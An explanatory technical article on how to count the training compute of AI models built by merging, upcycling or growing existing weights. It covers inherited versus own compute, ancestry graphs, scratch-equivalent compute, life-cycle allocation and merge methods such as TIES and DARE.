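# Counting the training compute of merged, upcycled and grown AI models

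## What is inherited compute, and why is it hard to count?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. If a model starts from random numbers and is trained in a single run, anyone who knows its size and the amount of training data can estimate its training compute with a one-line calculation. But developers build many models by averaging, copying or extending the finished weights of existing ones. Most of such a model's abilities rest on earlier computation, called inherited compute, which another company often paid for.

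A small medical model shows why inherited compute is hard to count. Llama-2-7B is a language model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and released for download in 2023. Meta tuned it for conversation to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, and a group led from the Swiss university EPFL trained it further on medical papers and guidelines to make Meditron-7B. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, combined these two descendants by plain interpolation, which makes each number in the new model a weighted average of the numbers in the same position in the old ones. Nobody trained the merged model, yet it scored higher than both parents on all six tests the group ran, three medical and three general. On questions from the US medical licensing exam it scored 39.1, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9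 for the chat model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 48.4, against 33.1 and 46.4 respectively. Some of these margins are under one point, so it is safer to conclude that the merged model kept the strengths of both parents than that it surpassed them.

Averaging of this kind needs very little hardware. The group's software, MergeKit, loads only the pieces of each model that it needs at a given moment, so it can run on a laptop with no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* (2026) reports that a merge with MergeKit took 196.5 seconds on one data-centre GPU. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports merging much smaller models in seconds on an ordinary processor, and points out that a merge requires only the weights, not the training data or training software.

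The training compute of the merged medical model could be counted as only the compute used in a few minutes of averaging, or as all the compute that went into Llama-2-7B and its two descendants. Calculating both figures requires some vocabulary and one formula.

### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network is mostly a long chain of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are its weights, or parameters, and the arrangement of the matrices is its architecture. In gradient training, the weights usually start out random. At each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the network, which is called the forward pass, and measures how badly the network predicted each next token. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find how a small change to each weight would raise or lower that error. These results make up the gradient. Software called the optimizer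 then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers who intend to resume a run also save the optimizer's state. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that MergeKit works only on the weight files, without using the optimizer's state or running a backward pass.

Pretraining is the first and longest training run, on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that starts from the pretrained weights and adapts them for a particular purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. These figures predate the long reinforcement-learning runs behind recent reasoning models, so they are a poor guide to those models, but they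 suit models of Llama 2's generation. Meditron, which starts from Llama 2, is slightly above the usual 1%. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) describes a training set of 46.7 billion tokens, a little over 2% of what Llama 2 had already processed. The paper calls this continued pretraining because the method is the same as in the first run and only the text differs.

The arithmetic also depends on the difference between a model's total and active parameters. In a dense network, every weight helps process every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces single blocks with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Its total parameters are all the weights that the developer has to store, and its active parameters are the weights that a single token passes through. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has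 about 1 billion active parameters out of about 7 billion in total, as its name indicates.

### Where the 6 in 6ND comes from

The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and the 6 is simple to derive. Take a single matrix with n weights. When a token passes through it, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight, or 2n. The backward pass needs two more products of the same size. One gives the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer below needs in order to continue the calculation. The other gives the gradient for the weights themselves, which the optimizer needs. Each costs 2n, as *TESSERA v2* (2026) sets out for a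 general linear layer. Over the whole network this comes to

2N (forward) + 2N (gradients for inputs) + 2N (gradients for weights) = 6N FLOP per token.

Running a model without training it takes only a forward pass, which is 2N FLOPs per token. Training also includes this compute when a model generates its own practice material. In reinforcement learning, for example, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each answer, another for a reference model to score it, and the usual 6N to learn from it, for a total of about 10N per generated token.

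For Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the formula gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

Reported GPU time provides an independent check on the formula's answer. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 184,320 GPU-hours for this model on Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so the chips could have performed 2.1 × 10²³ operations at full speed. Chips never run at full speed, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% of peak as typical for large runs on its methods page, *Estimation*. That would put the total between 6.2 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³. The formula's answer falls in the middle of that range and implies that the chips ran at about 41% of peak.

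The estimate is still rough. Attention compares tokens with each other, and the estimate leaves out the part of that calculation that grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts attention at typically less than 10% of the total for the models it covers. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded from N the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The constant is not 6 for every architecture, and *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives a usual range of 5 to 8. For a mixture of experts, N has to be the active parameters, since the other experts are not used for a given token. Using the total for OLMoE-1B-7B would overstate its training compute about sevenfold.

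### Two answers for one model

We can now use the formula to calculate the two numbers for the merged medical model. We call the models whose weights are reused the parents, and the model built from them the child. The child's own compute is whatever its makers used after taking over the parents' weights. For this model, the merge took two multiplications and one addition for each of 7 billion weights, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which is less than a forward pass over two tokens.

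The child model's inherited compute is the compute used to train its parents and their ancestors. Llama-2-7B accounts for 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. One pass over Meditron's medical text adds about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and chat tuning adds perhaps 1 × 10²¹ if it used close to the usual 1% of pretraining compute. The child's cumulative compute, which is its own plus its inherited compute, is about 8.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about four trillion times its own compute.

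Even the larger answer depends on how shared training is counted, because both parents descend from the same pretraining run. Adding up each parent's full history counts that run twice and brings the total to 1.7 × 10²³. Under the terms used here, each training run in the ancestry counts once, but other conventions exist.

Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They judged that the exact details were not critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. That reasoning is reasonable for an error of 20 or 30% in the constant, but not for a factor of four trillion, where the disagreement is over which operations belong to the model.

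### Merging, upcycling and growth

Other ways of building a model from existing weights usually leave a smaller gap between own and cumulative compute than averaging does.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one by arithmetic, without gradient training. The common methods only work on models that share an architecture and a pretrained ancestor, as in the medical case.

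Sparse upcycling builds a mixture-of-experts model from a trained dense model. The developer makes the experts by copying the dense model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, then adds a router and usually continues training.

Model growth starts a larger network from the weights of a smaller trained one by adding layers, width or experts. Depth up-scaling, for example, stacks copies of a model's layers into a deeper network and then trains that network further.

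Upcycling or growing a model is normally followed by a training run, and 6ND gives a fair estimate of that run's compute. But the estimate doesn't include how much longer the run would have had to be if the weights had started out random.

### Who needs the number

Inheritance causes the least trouble for people who estimate the energy use of AI, because their totals should include each training run exactly once. Wang and colleagues converted compute estimates into electricity and then carbon emissions for 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Their total is about 60,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, give or take 24,000. They estimate 33 tonnes for Llama-2-7B, close to the 31 that Meta disclosed. Their estimates are less accurate for mixtures of experts, such as OLMoE-1B-7B, for which they give 30 tonnes against a disclosed 18. The electricity for Llama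 2's pretraining was used in 2023 or before, and no later merge used it again. Touvron and colleagues made the same point in favour of open release, since other companies would not have to repeat the pretraining. An estimator who assigned every descendant its cumulative compute would count the same emissions repeatedly.

Researchers who compare training methods need to give each method the same compute budget. A typical example is *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which studies a method that trains a model on synthetic sequences before ordinary text. Because any extra training might help, the paper fixes the total number of FLOP, directly measures the compute used by one training step, and calculates how many steps each phase gets. Matching the number of tokens would have been unfair because the synthetic data has a smaller vocabulary, so each of its tokens takes less compute to process.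 A fair budget is harder to define when weights are reused. A grown model can seem to need little compute compared with one trained from random weights if the parent's training is left out, but this advantage is much smaller if the parent's training is counted. Which comparison is right depends on whether the parent already existed for some other reason.

Regulators need to know a model's training compute as a sign of what the model might be able to do. This use rests on scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the compute used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05 when model size and data are well chosen, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is therefore a good first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny. It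 is an imperfect measure of risk, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. The European Union has thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

They also argue that such thresholds are fairly hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model. That seems right for a given architecture and training method, starting from random weights. But it fails for the merged medical model if inherited compute is excluded, because its makers used almost no compute themselves and did not get a weaker model. The argument holds again if inherited compute is included, but then the result depends on the counting rule. The medical model comes to just under 10²³ FLOP if each run is counted once, and well over that if Llama 2's pretraining is counted twice. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles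 for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities create loopholes, since developers have a reason to pick the accounting that makes a model look small.

Cumulative compute doesn't include all the compute used to develop a model, even one trained from random weights. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. A developer who downloads a parent model's weights also benefits from that exploratory work, but 6ND doesn't include any of it.

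## In what ways can inherited compute be counted?

The merged medical model has two possible inherited totals because its parents share a pretraining run, which can be counted once or twice. To count shared runs correctly, an analyst has to know which run started from which, and still has to choose among at least five quantities.

### Ancestry as a graph

A tree of models is enough to describe fine-tuning. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree whose root is a pretrained model and in which every other model has exactly one parent. A merged model has two or more parents, so it doesn't fit in such a tree. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. Each point is a model at one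 moment in its training, and each arrow is a change to the weights, such as fine-tuning or merging.

Compute is easier to count if each point in the graph stands for a training run and is labeled with that run's FLOP. An arrow leads from one run to another if the second started from the first one's weights. A merge is also a point, with several incoming arrows and almost no FLOP. If a new model starts from a checkpoint saved halfway through a run, that run must be split into two points, because the new model inherits only the first half's compute.

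In the formulas below, c(m) is the compute of the run that produced model m. The ancestors of m are all the runs that have a path of arrows leading to m.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own compute | c(m) | How much computation did this model's makers add? |
| Plain sum | S(m) = c(m) + the sum of S(p) over all parents p | What do the parents' totals add up to? |
| Cumulative compute | T(m) = c(m) + the sum of c(r) over all ancestors r, each counted once | How much computation produced these weights? |
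| Scratch-equivalent compute | E(m) = the FLOP needed to train m's design from random weights to m's performance | How much training would it take to do without the parents? |
| Allocated share | H(m) = the sum of f(r, m) × c(r) over m's own run and its ancestors, where the fractions f for each run r add up to 1 across all the models that use it | How much should this model carry if no computation is to be charged twice? |

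Reuse credit follows from two of these. It is R(m) = E(m) − c(m), the new training that the parents' weights replaced.

### Why the plain sum counts the base several times

Suppose a developer starts from a base model with 7 billion parameters that took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, the same as Llama-2-7B. The developer fine-tunes three copies on 1 billion tokens each, which takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per copy, and then averages their weights. The merged model's own compute is just the averaging, which takes five operations per weight, or 3.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

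Each fine-tuned parent has a total of 8.4 × 10²² + 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Adding up the three totals gives the plain sum:

3 × (8.4 × 10²² + 4.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Cumulative compute includes the base only once:

8.4 × 10²² + 3 × (4.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The first figure is above 10²³ FLOP, one of the European Union's thresholds, and the second is below it. Almost all of the difference comes from counting one pretraining run three times.

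The plain sum counts a run once for every path that leads from it to the model, and the number of paths can grow quickly. If someone merges two fine-tuned versions of a base model in two different proportions, then merges the two results in the same way, and so on, the base's contribution doubles with every round. After seven rounds the plain sum includes the base 128 times and exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, though nobody has done any training since the two fine-tuning runs.

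The plain sum is correct if the parents have no ancestors in common, but most merges combine models that share some. *MERGE³* (2025), a study of automated merging, uses 27 descendants of Mistral-7B, an open model. A plain sum over a merge of all 27 would count Mistral-7B's pretraining at least 27 times. Overlap can be harder to spot among models like the 143 that *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists in the family of Qwen 2.5-7B, another open model. Developers made these by fine-tuning, merging or repeated merging.

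Cumulative compute avoids the error but requires the graph, most of which is missing. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent. An analyst who knows each parent's cumulative compute but not how the parents are related can still bound the child's inherited compute. It is at least the largest of the parents' totals, if one parent's history contains all the others, and at most their sum, if the parents share no history. For the three-way merge, those bounds are 8.4 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model could fall on either side of 10²³.

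Adding together the cumulative totals of related models counts their shared training more than once. Epoch AI's database includes the compute used to pretrain a base model in a model's training compute, and gives fine-tuning compute in a separate column. That works for looking up one model. But when Epoch AI compared the training compute of Chinese and other models, it avoided double counting by removing those that developers had separately fine-tuned from another model, such as Google's Med-PaLM.

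The total also depends on which runs the graph includes. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer pays for upstream of the final system, including the training of a teacher model whose outputs the new model learns from. They would exclude openly available resources that already existed, except perhaps those the same developer released recently, for example in the last six months. If another company had released the 7-billion-parameter base, this rule would leave only the three fine-tuning runs and the merge, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They leave open how regulators should treat several near-identical derivatives of one base.

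### Scratch-equivalent compute and Barnett's forecast

Own, summed and cumulative compute all count training runs that took place. Scratch-equivalent compute counts a usually hypothetical run that trains the child from scratch, and it is used to measure how much the child gained from its parents' weights.

Matthew Barnett's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (Epoch AI, 2023) defines adjusted compute as the hypothetical compute needed to train a model from scratch to the performance that the actual model reached with recycling. The benefit of recycling is the ratio A/C, where A is adjusted compute and C is what Barnett called real compute. A ratio above 1 means that recycling helped.

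The report covers two kinds of recycling. In kickstarting, a new model learns from an older model's outputs early in training. In model augmentation, developers reuse the older model's weights and train them further, perhaps in a larger network, so upcycling and growth belong here. For kickstarting, Barnett assumed that a developer trains one model a year and that each run uses r times as much compute as the last:

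Cₙ = r × Cₙ₋₁, A₁ = C₁, Aₙ = Cₙ + α × Aₙ₋₁.

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the previous model's adjusted compute that carries over. Dividing the last equation by Cₙ gives the ratio for one year in terms of the ratio for the year before, and over many years it settles at

A/C = r / (r − α), provided that r is greater than α.

Barnett assumed that compute grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, with perfect carry-over (α = 1), the ratio is 1.3, so a developer who recycled perfectly every year would get the equivalent of 30% more compute. If better algorithms are included, effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year and the ratio falls to 1.1. The benefit would be large only if budgets stopped growing. If hardware efficiency improved about 1.3-fold a year and nothing else changed, the ratio would be 4.1. Barnett expected only modest gains because when each run is several times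 bigger than the last, all the earlier runs together add little.

Augmentation looked worse, because old weights tie the developer to an old architecture. Here Barnett used

Aₙ = β × Pₙ × Cₙ + Aₙ₋₁,

where Pₙ is the efficiency of the current year's algorithms and β is the fraction of it that the reused design can exploit. Training from scratch would give Pₙ × Cₙ. At 10.5-fold growth, the equation implies that reuse beats a fresh start only if β is above about 0.9. Barnett concluded that developers would probably not augment a model more than a few times in a row, if at all.

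The equations show that C excludes the parent's training. Cₙ is the budget of the current run alone, so real compute means that run's own compute, and the reuse credit is α × Aₙ₋₁. If C included all earlier runs, then with perfect carry-over A would equal C in every year and the benefit ratio would always be exactly 1. In the kickstarting model, recycling never yields more than a single run with the same total compute would. The developer gains only by not having to repeat the earlier computation.

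The equations also assume that each model has only one parent. Adding up the parents' adjusted compute would extend them to several parents, but at α = 1 this would give the plain sum, with the same double counting.

Later estimates of the savings are higher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators assume a compute saving of 20 to 76% for model expansion (their term for model growth), which corresponds to an A/C of between 1.25 and 4.2. For other reuse, mainly distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs), they suggest assuming a saving of up to about tenfold.

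Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold figure is weak evidence against Barnett. It rests largely on examples of students that are much smaller than their teachers or used much less compute, such as Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. The relevant comparison is between the student and an equally good model trained without a teacher. When they plot distilled models against undistilled ones, the best distilled models need 60% less compute for the same performance, a 2.5-fold saving. They also caution that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure savings.

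The expansion figures are a better test of the cap on α. Under Barnett's assumptions, a parent can't save more compute than was used to train it, so a 76% saving requires a parent trained with at least 76% of the compute needed to train the child from scratch. If a parent trained with less compute gave the same saving, the cap would be wrong. The range of savings alone doesn't settle this, because it leaves out the parents' training compute.

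Barnett's conclusion therefore still looks reasonable for the case it was meant for, a developer whose next run is several times bigger than the last. These estimates don't confirm it, though, because none comes from a series of successive frontier models. The conclusion does not carry over to people who add little compute of their own. If the three-way merge performs about as well as its base, its A/C is around two trillion. Barnett's model rules this case out by assuming that every run is bigger than the one before. Barnett also acknowledges that α may vary with scale, and that some ways of recycling may fit neither of the report's categories.

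### Why scratch-equivalent compute is hard to pin down

A model's scratch-equivalent compute depends on the test used to judge performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated a closely related quantity, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the training compute an unimproved model would have needed to match the improved model's score, divided by the compute actually used. One of their cases is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions, using about 0.3% of the original training compute. The gain was more than 3,900-fold on instruction following and more than 130-fold on some other language tests, but there was no gain on many others. InstructGPT's scratch-equivalent compute could therefore be about the same as GPT-3's or thousands of times greater, depending on the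 test.

Part of that spread comes from the choice of data. Davidson and colleagues assume that the extra compute is used to train on additional general pretraining text, which is an inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions. A comparison run that included suitable examples would need far less compute. Davidson and colleagues also worked from published results, which often gave only a lower bound.

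The comparison run also has to be well tuned. Poor settings make it use more compute than necessary, which inflates the reuse credit. The credit is the comparison run's compute minus the child's own, so the error is proportionally larger in the credit. Suppose a child used 6 units of its own compute and a well-tuned comparison would need 10, which makes the credit 4. If a badly tuned comparison needs 20, the comparison figure doubles but the credit more than triples, to 14. Even a well-tuned run can overstate the credit if it keeps the child's exact design, since a model of another size might reach the same score with less compute.

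Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) ran comparisons of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measuring data instead of compute. They pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. They defined effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a Python-only model needed to match the fine-tuned model's prediction error. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about a thousand times the fine-tuning data. If the model sees each token once, multiplying D_T in tokens by 6N gives a rough reuse credit in FLOP.

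Their results show how much the credit depends on how far the child is trained. When Python was scarce, they found that

D_T ∝ (fine-tuning data)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38.

Ten times as much fine-tuning data therefore raises the credit by only about 50%, while the child's own compute rises tenfold. With plentiful data, the credit of the smallest models became negative, meaning that they did worse than models trained from scratch, even after training on 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pretraining had left the weights in a state from which they adapted poorly. They add that better-tuned training settings might have fixed it and that large models might behave differently. The exact figures are uncertain because the settings had been tuned for training from scratch on ordinary text, and because training on the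 smallest datasets ended before the learning rate had finished warming up.

Scratch-equivalent compute sometimes has no finite value. On a small, fixed dataset of Python code, the models trained from scratch stopped improving regardless of size, while the pretrained ones continued to improve. No amount of compute would have closed that gap without more data. Anyone reporting scratch-equivalent compute therefore has to state what data the hypothetical from-scratch run may use.

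There can also be a limit in the other direction, on how much a parent can give. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the child's error with the formula

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining, f the amount of fine-tuning, and the other symbols are fitted constants (unrelated to the ones above). As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but G, the transfer gap, remains. If G is large, further pretraining of the parent hardly improves the child. The child's cumulative compute continues to rise with every additional token, but its scratch-equivalent compute levels off.

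### Dividing the parent's compute among its descendants

The last measure comes from life-cycle assessment, the standard method for working out a product's environmental burden from raw material to disposal. Recycling raises a similar problem there, because several products use the same aluminium or paper fibre in turn, and each should be assigned part of the burden of producing that material.

The international standard, ISO 14044, has rules for this, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/TR 14049* (2012) reproduces with worked examples. The shares must add up to the original total. Practitioners should base them on physical properties such as mass if that is feasible, otherwise on economic value, and otherwise on the number of times the material is used. One example is a paperboard of which 70% goes on to recycling. The recycled fibre has 2.225 uses on average, including the first.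 The original board therefore carries

0.30 + 0.70 / 2.225 ≈ 0.61

of the burden of its production, and the later products together carry the other 0.39.

The first two bases, physical quantity and economic value, don't work well for open models. *Wasted large language models* (Husom, Nylund and Prillard, 2026) treats fine-tuning and merging as forms of recycling, but points out that people can copy a model without limit and that it doesn't wear out. A kilogram of fibre can only be in one product at a time, but every descendant can have all of the base model's weights at once, so there is no physical quantity to divide. Economic value fails because the price of openly released weights is usually zero, so the child would carry none of the parent's compute.

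All of a model's weights can be reused, so the 0.70 in the paperboard formula becomes 1 and the original's share is one divided by the number of uses. In the example above, five models use the base's pretraining: the base itself, the three fine-tuned models and the merge. Each carries 8.4 × 10²² / 5, or about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. For each fine-tuning run, the fine-tuned model and the merge each carry half the compute. All the shares add up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the same as the merge's cumulative compute, as the standard requires.

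Nobody knows the final number of uses. If the base had a family of 143 models, as Qwen 2.5-7B does, an equal share would be about 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²². *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) notes that unknown third parties can reuse and modify the model, which limits what any single assessment can cover. The same problem arises in recycling. According to a draft annex to ISO 14044, recorded in Weidema's *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* (2018), practitioners can determine the number of cycles only in exceptional cases, so they mostly use market prices.

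Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, divide a model's training cost by the total number of queries it will ever answer. An analyst could similarly divide a base model's compute among its descendants in proportion to how much each one is used. This would prevent hundreds of unused models from diluting the shares of the popular ones. But it requires usage figures that developers rarely publish. Fernandez and colleagues also found that the cost per query is extremely sensitive to the model's assumed lifespan until the model has been used tens of billions of times.

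Life-cycle researchers have not agreed on one method for recycled materials either. Ekvall, Björklund and colleagues (2020) compare twelve methods in *Modeling recycling in life cycle assessment* and report that the debate has gone on since the early 1990s. The easiest method, the simple cut-off, assigns the original production to the first product and only the recycling process to the next. Applied to models, it gives own compute. Ekvall, Björklund and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in purpose. Some assessments estimate a product's share of the world's existing environmental burdens, so the shares must add up to the total. Others estimate how total burdens change because the product exists, and these include production that recycling avoided, much as reuse credit measures avoided training.

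An allocated share suits the first purpose, but it is a poor indicator of what a model can do. The share falls whenever somebody else builds on the same base, even though the model hasn't changed.

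## What does a model made by averaging weights cost, and what does it inherit?

The main methods for merging models are short formulas, which differ in how they treat disagreements between the parents.

### From plain averaging to TIES and DARE

The simplest method gives every parent the same weight. If k parents have weights θ₁ to θₖ, the merged model is

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, call this a uniform soup. They prefer a greedy soup. To make one, the developer ranks the fine-tuned models by accuracy on held-out data, starts with the best, and tries adding each of the others in turn, keeping it only if the accuracy of the average doesn't fall. In their main test, they fine-tuned the image model CLIP on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, 72 times with different training settings. The best single model classified 80.38%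 of test images correctly, the uniform soup 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. On five sets of less familiar images, such as sketches, both soups beat the best single model by about three points or more.

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, treats two parents as arrows from the origin and moves along the arc between them instead of the straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × θ₂,

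where Ω is the angle between the arrows and t runs from 0 to 1. The midpoint of a straight line between two arrows of equal length is shorter than either of them, and the arc avoids this shrinkage. But two fine-tuned versions of one base usually differ so little that Ω is tiny, and then SLERP gives almost the same weights as plain averaging.

Task arithmetic works with changes to the weights. A parent's task vector is the difference between its weights and those of the base, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base. The developer adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a number λ and adds the result to the base:

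θ = θ_base + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ).

Here is the calculation for an invented model with four weights, fine-tuned once for mathematics and once for code.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics model | 1.40 | 1.99 | −0.70 | 0.52 |
| Code model | 1.20 | 2.30 | −1.50 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics task vector | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
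| Code task vector | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.60 | 2.29 | −1.20 | 0.51 |
| TIES, larger half kept, λ = 1 | 1.40 | 2.30 | −1.50 | 0.50 |

With λ = ½, task arithmetic would give the plain average of the two models. The third weight shows the main difficulty, which researchers call interference. Training on mathematics raised this weight by 0.30 and training on code lowered it by 0.50, so merging lowers it by 0.20, which suits neither task well.

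TIES is meant to reduce interference in three steps, which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes along with the other formulas. First, it sets the small entries of each task vector to zero. In the example, the mathematics vector keeps 0.40 and 0.30, and the code vector keeps 0.30 and −0.50. Then, for each weight, it picks the sign with the larger total, which is negative for the third weight. Finally, it averages only the changes that have that sign, so the change to the third weight comes only from the code model.

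Before the developer combines the task vectors, DARE sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the mathematics vector might become (0.80, 0, 0, 0.04). The division keeps the expected change to each weight the same, and the zeros mean that two vectors change fewer of the same weights.

With two parents, task arithmetic takes two subtractions, two additions and one multiplication per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 3.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than it takes to train the same model on a single token (6N, or 4.2 × 10¹⁰). With k parents the count is 2k + 1 per weight, so merging eight parents takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. TIES also ranks the entries of each task vector by size. Even at a hundred operations per weight for each of eight parents, a TIES merge would use only about as much compute as training on 130 tokens.

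Testing a merged model takes much more compute than making it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, score merged models on 30 million tokens in each of nine subjects. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred million times as much as the two-parent merge.

### Why averaging works

Averaging works for models fine-tuned from one base because they tend to stay in the same basin, a connected region of possible weights where error is low. Otherwise, the average of two good networks could easily be useless, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice and measured the error across the plane containing the starting point and both results. The error formed a bowl, and its lowest point was not at any of the three models. Averaging helped more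 when the directions of the two runs differed more. A model fine-tuned with a high learning rate may end up in another basin, which is one reason for the greedy recipe.

A calculation in ByteDance Seed's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) shows why averaging helps inside such a bowl. Near the bottom, at weights θ*, the error is approximately

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ = θ − θ* is a model's deviation from the bottom and H describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. If k models have deviations of similar size in unrelated directions, the deviations largely cancel, and the average has only about 1/k of a typical parent's excess error. ByteDance Seed emphasises cases where the deviations point in opposing directions. But the formula implies that the average always has a lower error than the parents' mean error, unless the parents are identical.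 Opposing deviations only make the gain larger. Beating the best parent is harder, and the bowl shape doesn't guarantee it.

Networks trained separately from different random weights generally cannot be averaged this way. Yadav and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which interpolating between two such networks caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy, while networks that had shared part of their training could be interpolated safely. One reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose two networks compute the same thing, but one has an edge detector first and a colour detector second, and the other has them in the opposite order. Averaging them position by position gives two identical neurons, each half edge detector and half colour detector. Some methods first reorder one network's neurons to match the other's, which can make separately trained networks mergeable.

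Ordinary averaging needs parents that share a base model, so for almost any merge that works, the plain sum of the parents' compute counts the same pretraining run more than once. The cumulative compute of an ordinary merge is that one pretraining run plus whatever training the parents added to it, which may be very little or quite a lot. The need for a shared base also means that a developer can't easily accumulate inherited compute by averaging models that ten companies pretrained independently.

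### Averaging checkpoints of one run

The parents can also be checkpoints of a single pretraining run. Developers average these mainly as a substitute for learning-rate decay. The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. Many developers keep it constant for most of pretraining, then lower it towards zero over the last part. This phase, called decay or annealing, lets the weights settle and raises the model's scores. A developer who wants to know halfway through how good the finished model would be has to branch off a copy and train it while lowering the learning rate.

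Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show why averaging can imitate decay. Let θ₀ be a checkpoint and g₁, g₂ and g₃ the total changes that training subtracts between it and the next three. The average of the four checkpoints is

(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) / 4 = θ₀ − ¾g₁ − ½g₂ − ¼g₃.

Later changes to the weights contribute less to the average, as they would if the learning rate had fallen linearly. The match is only approximate, because a run with a falling learning rate would have passed through different weights and computed different gradients.

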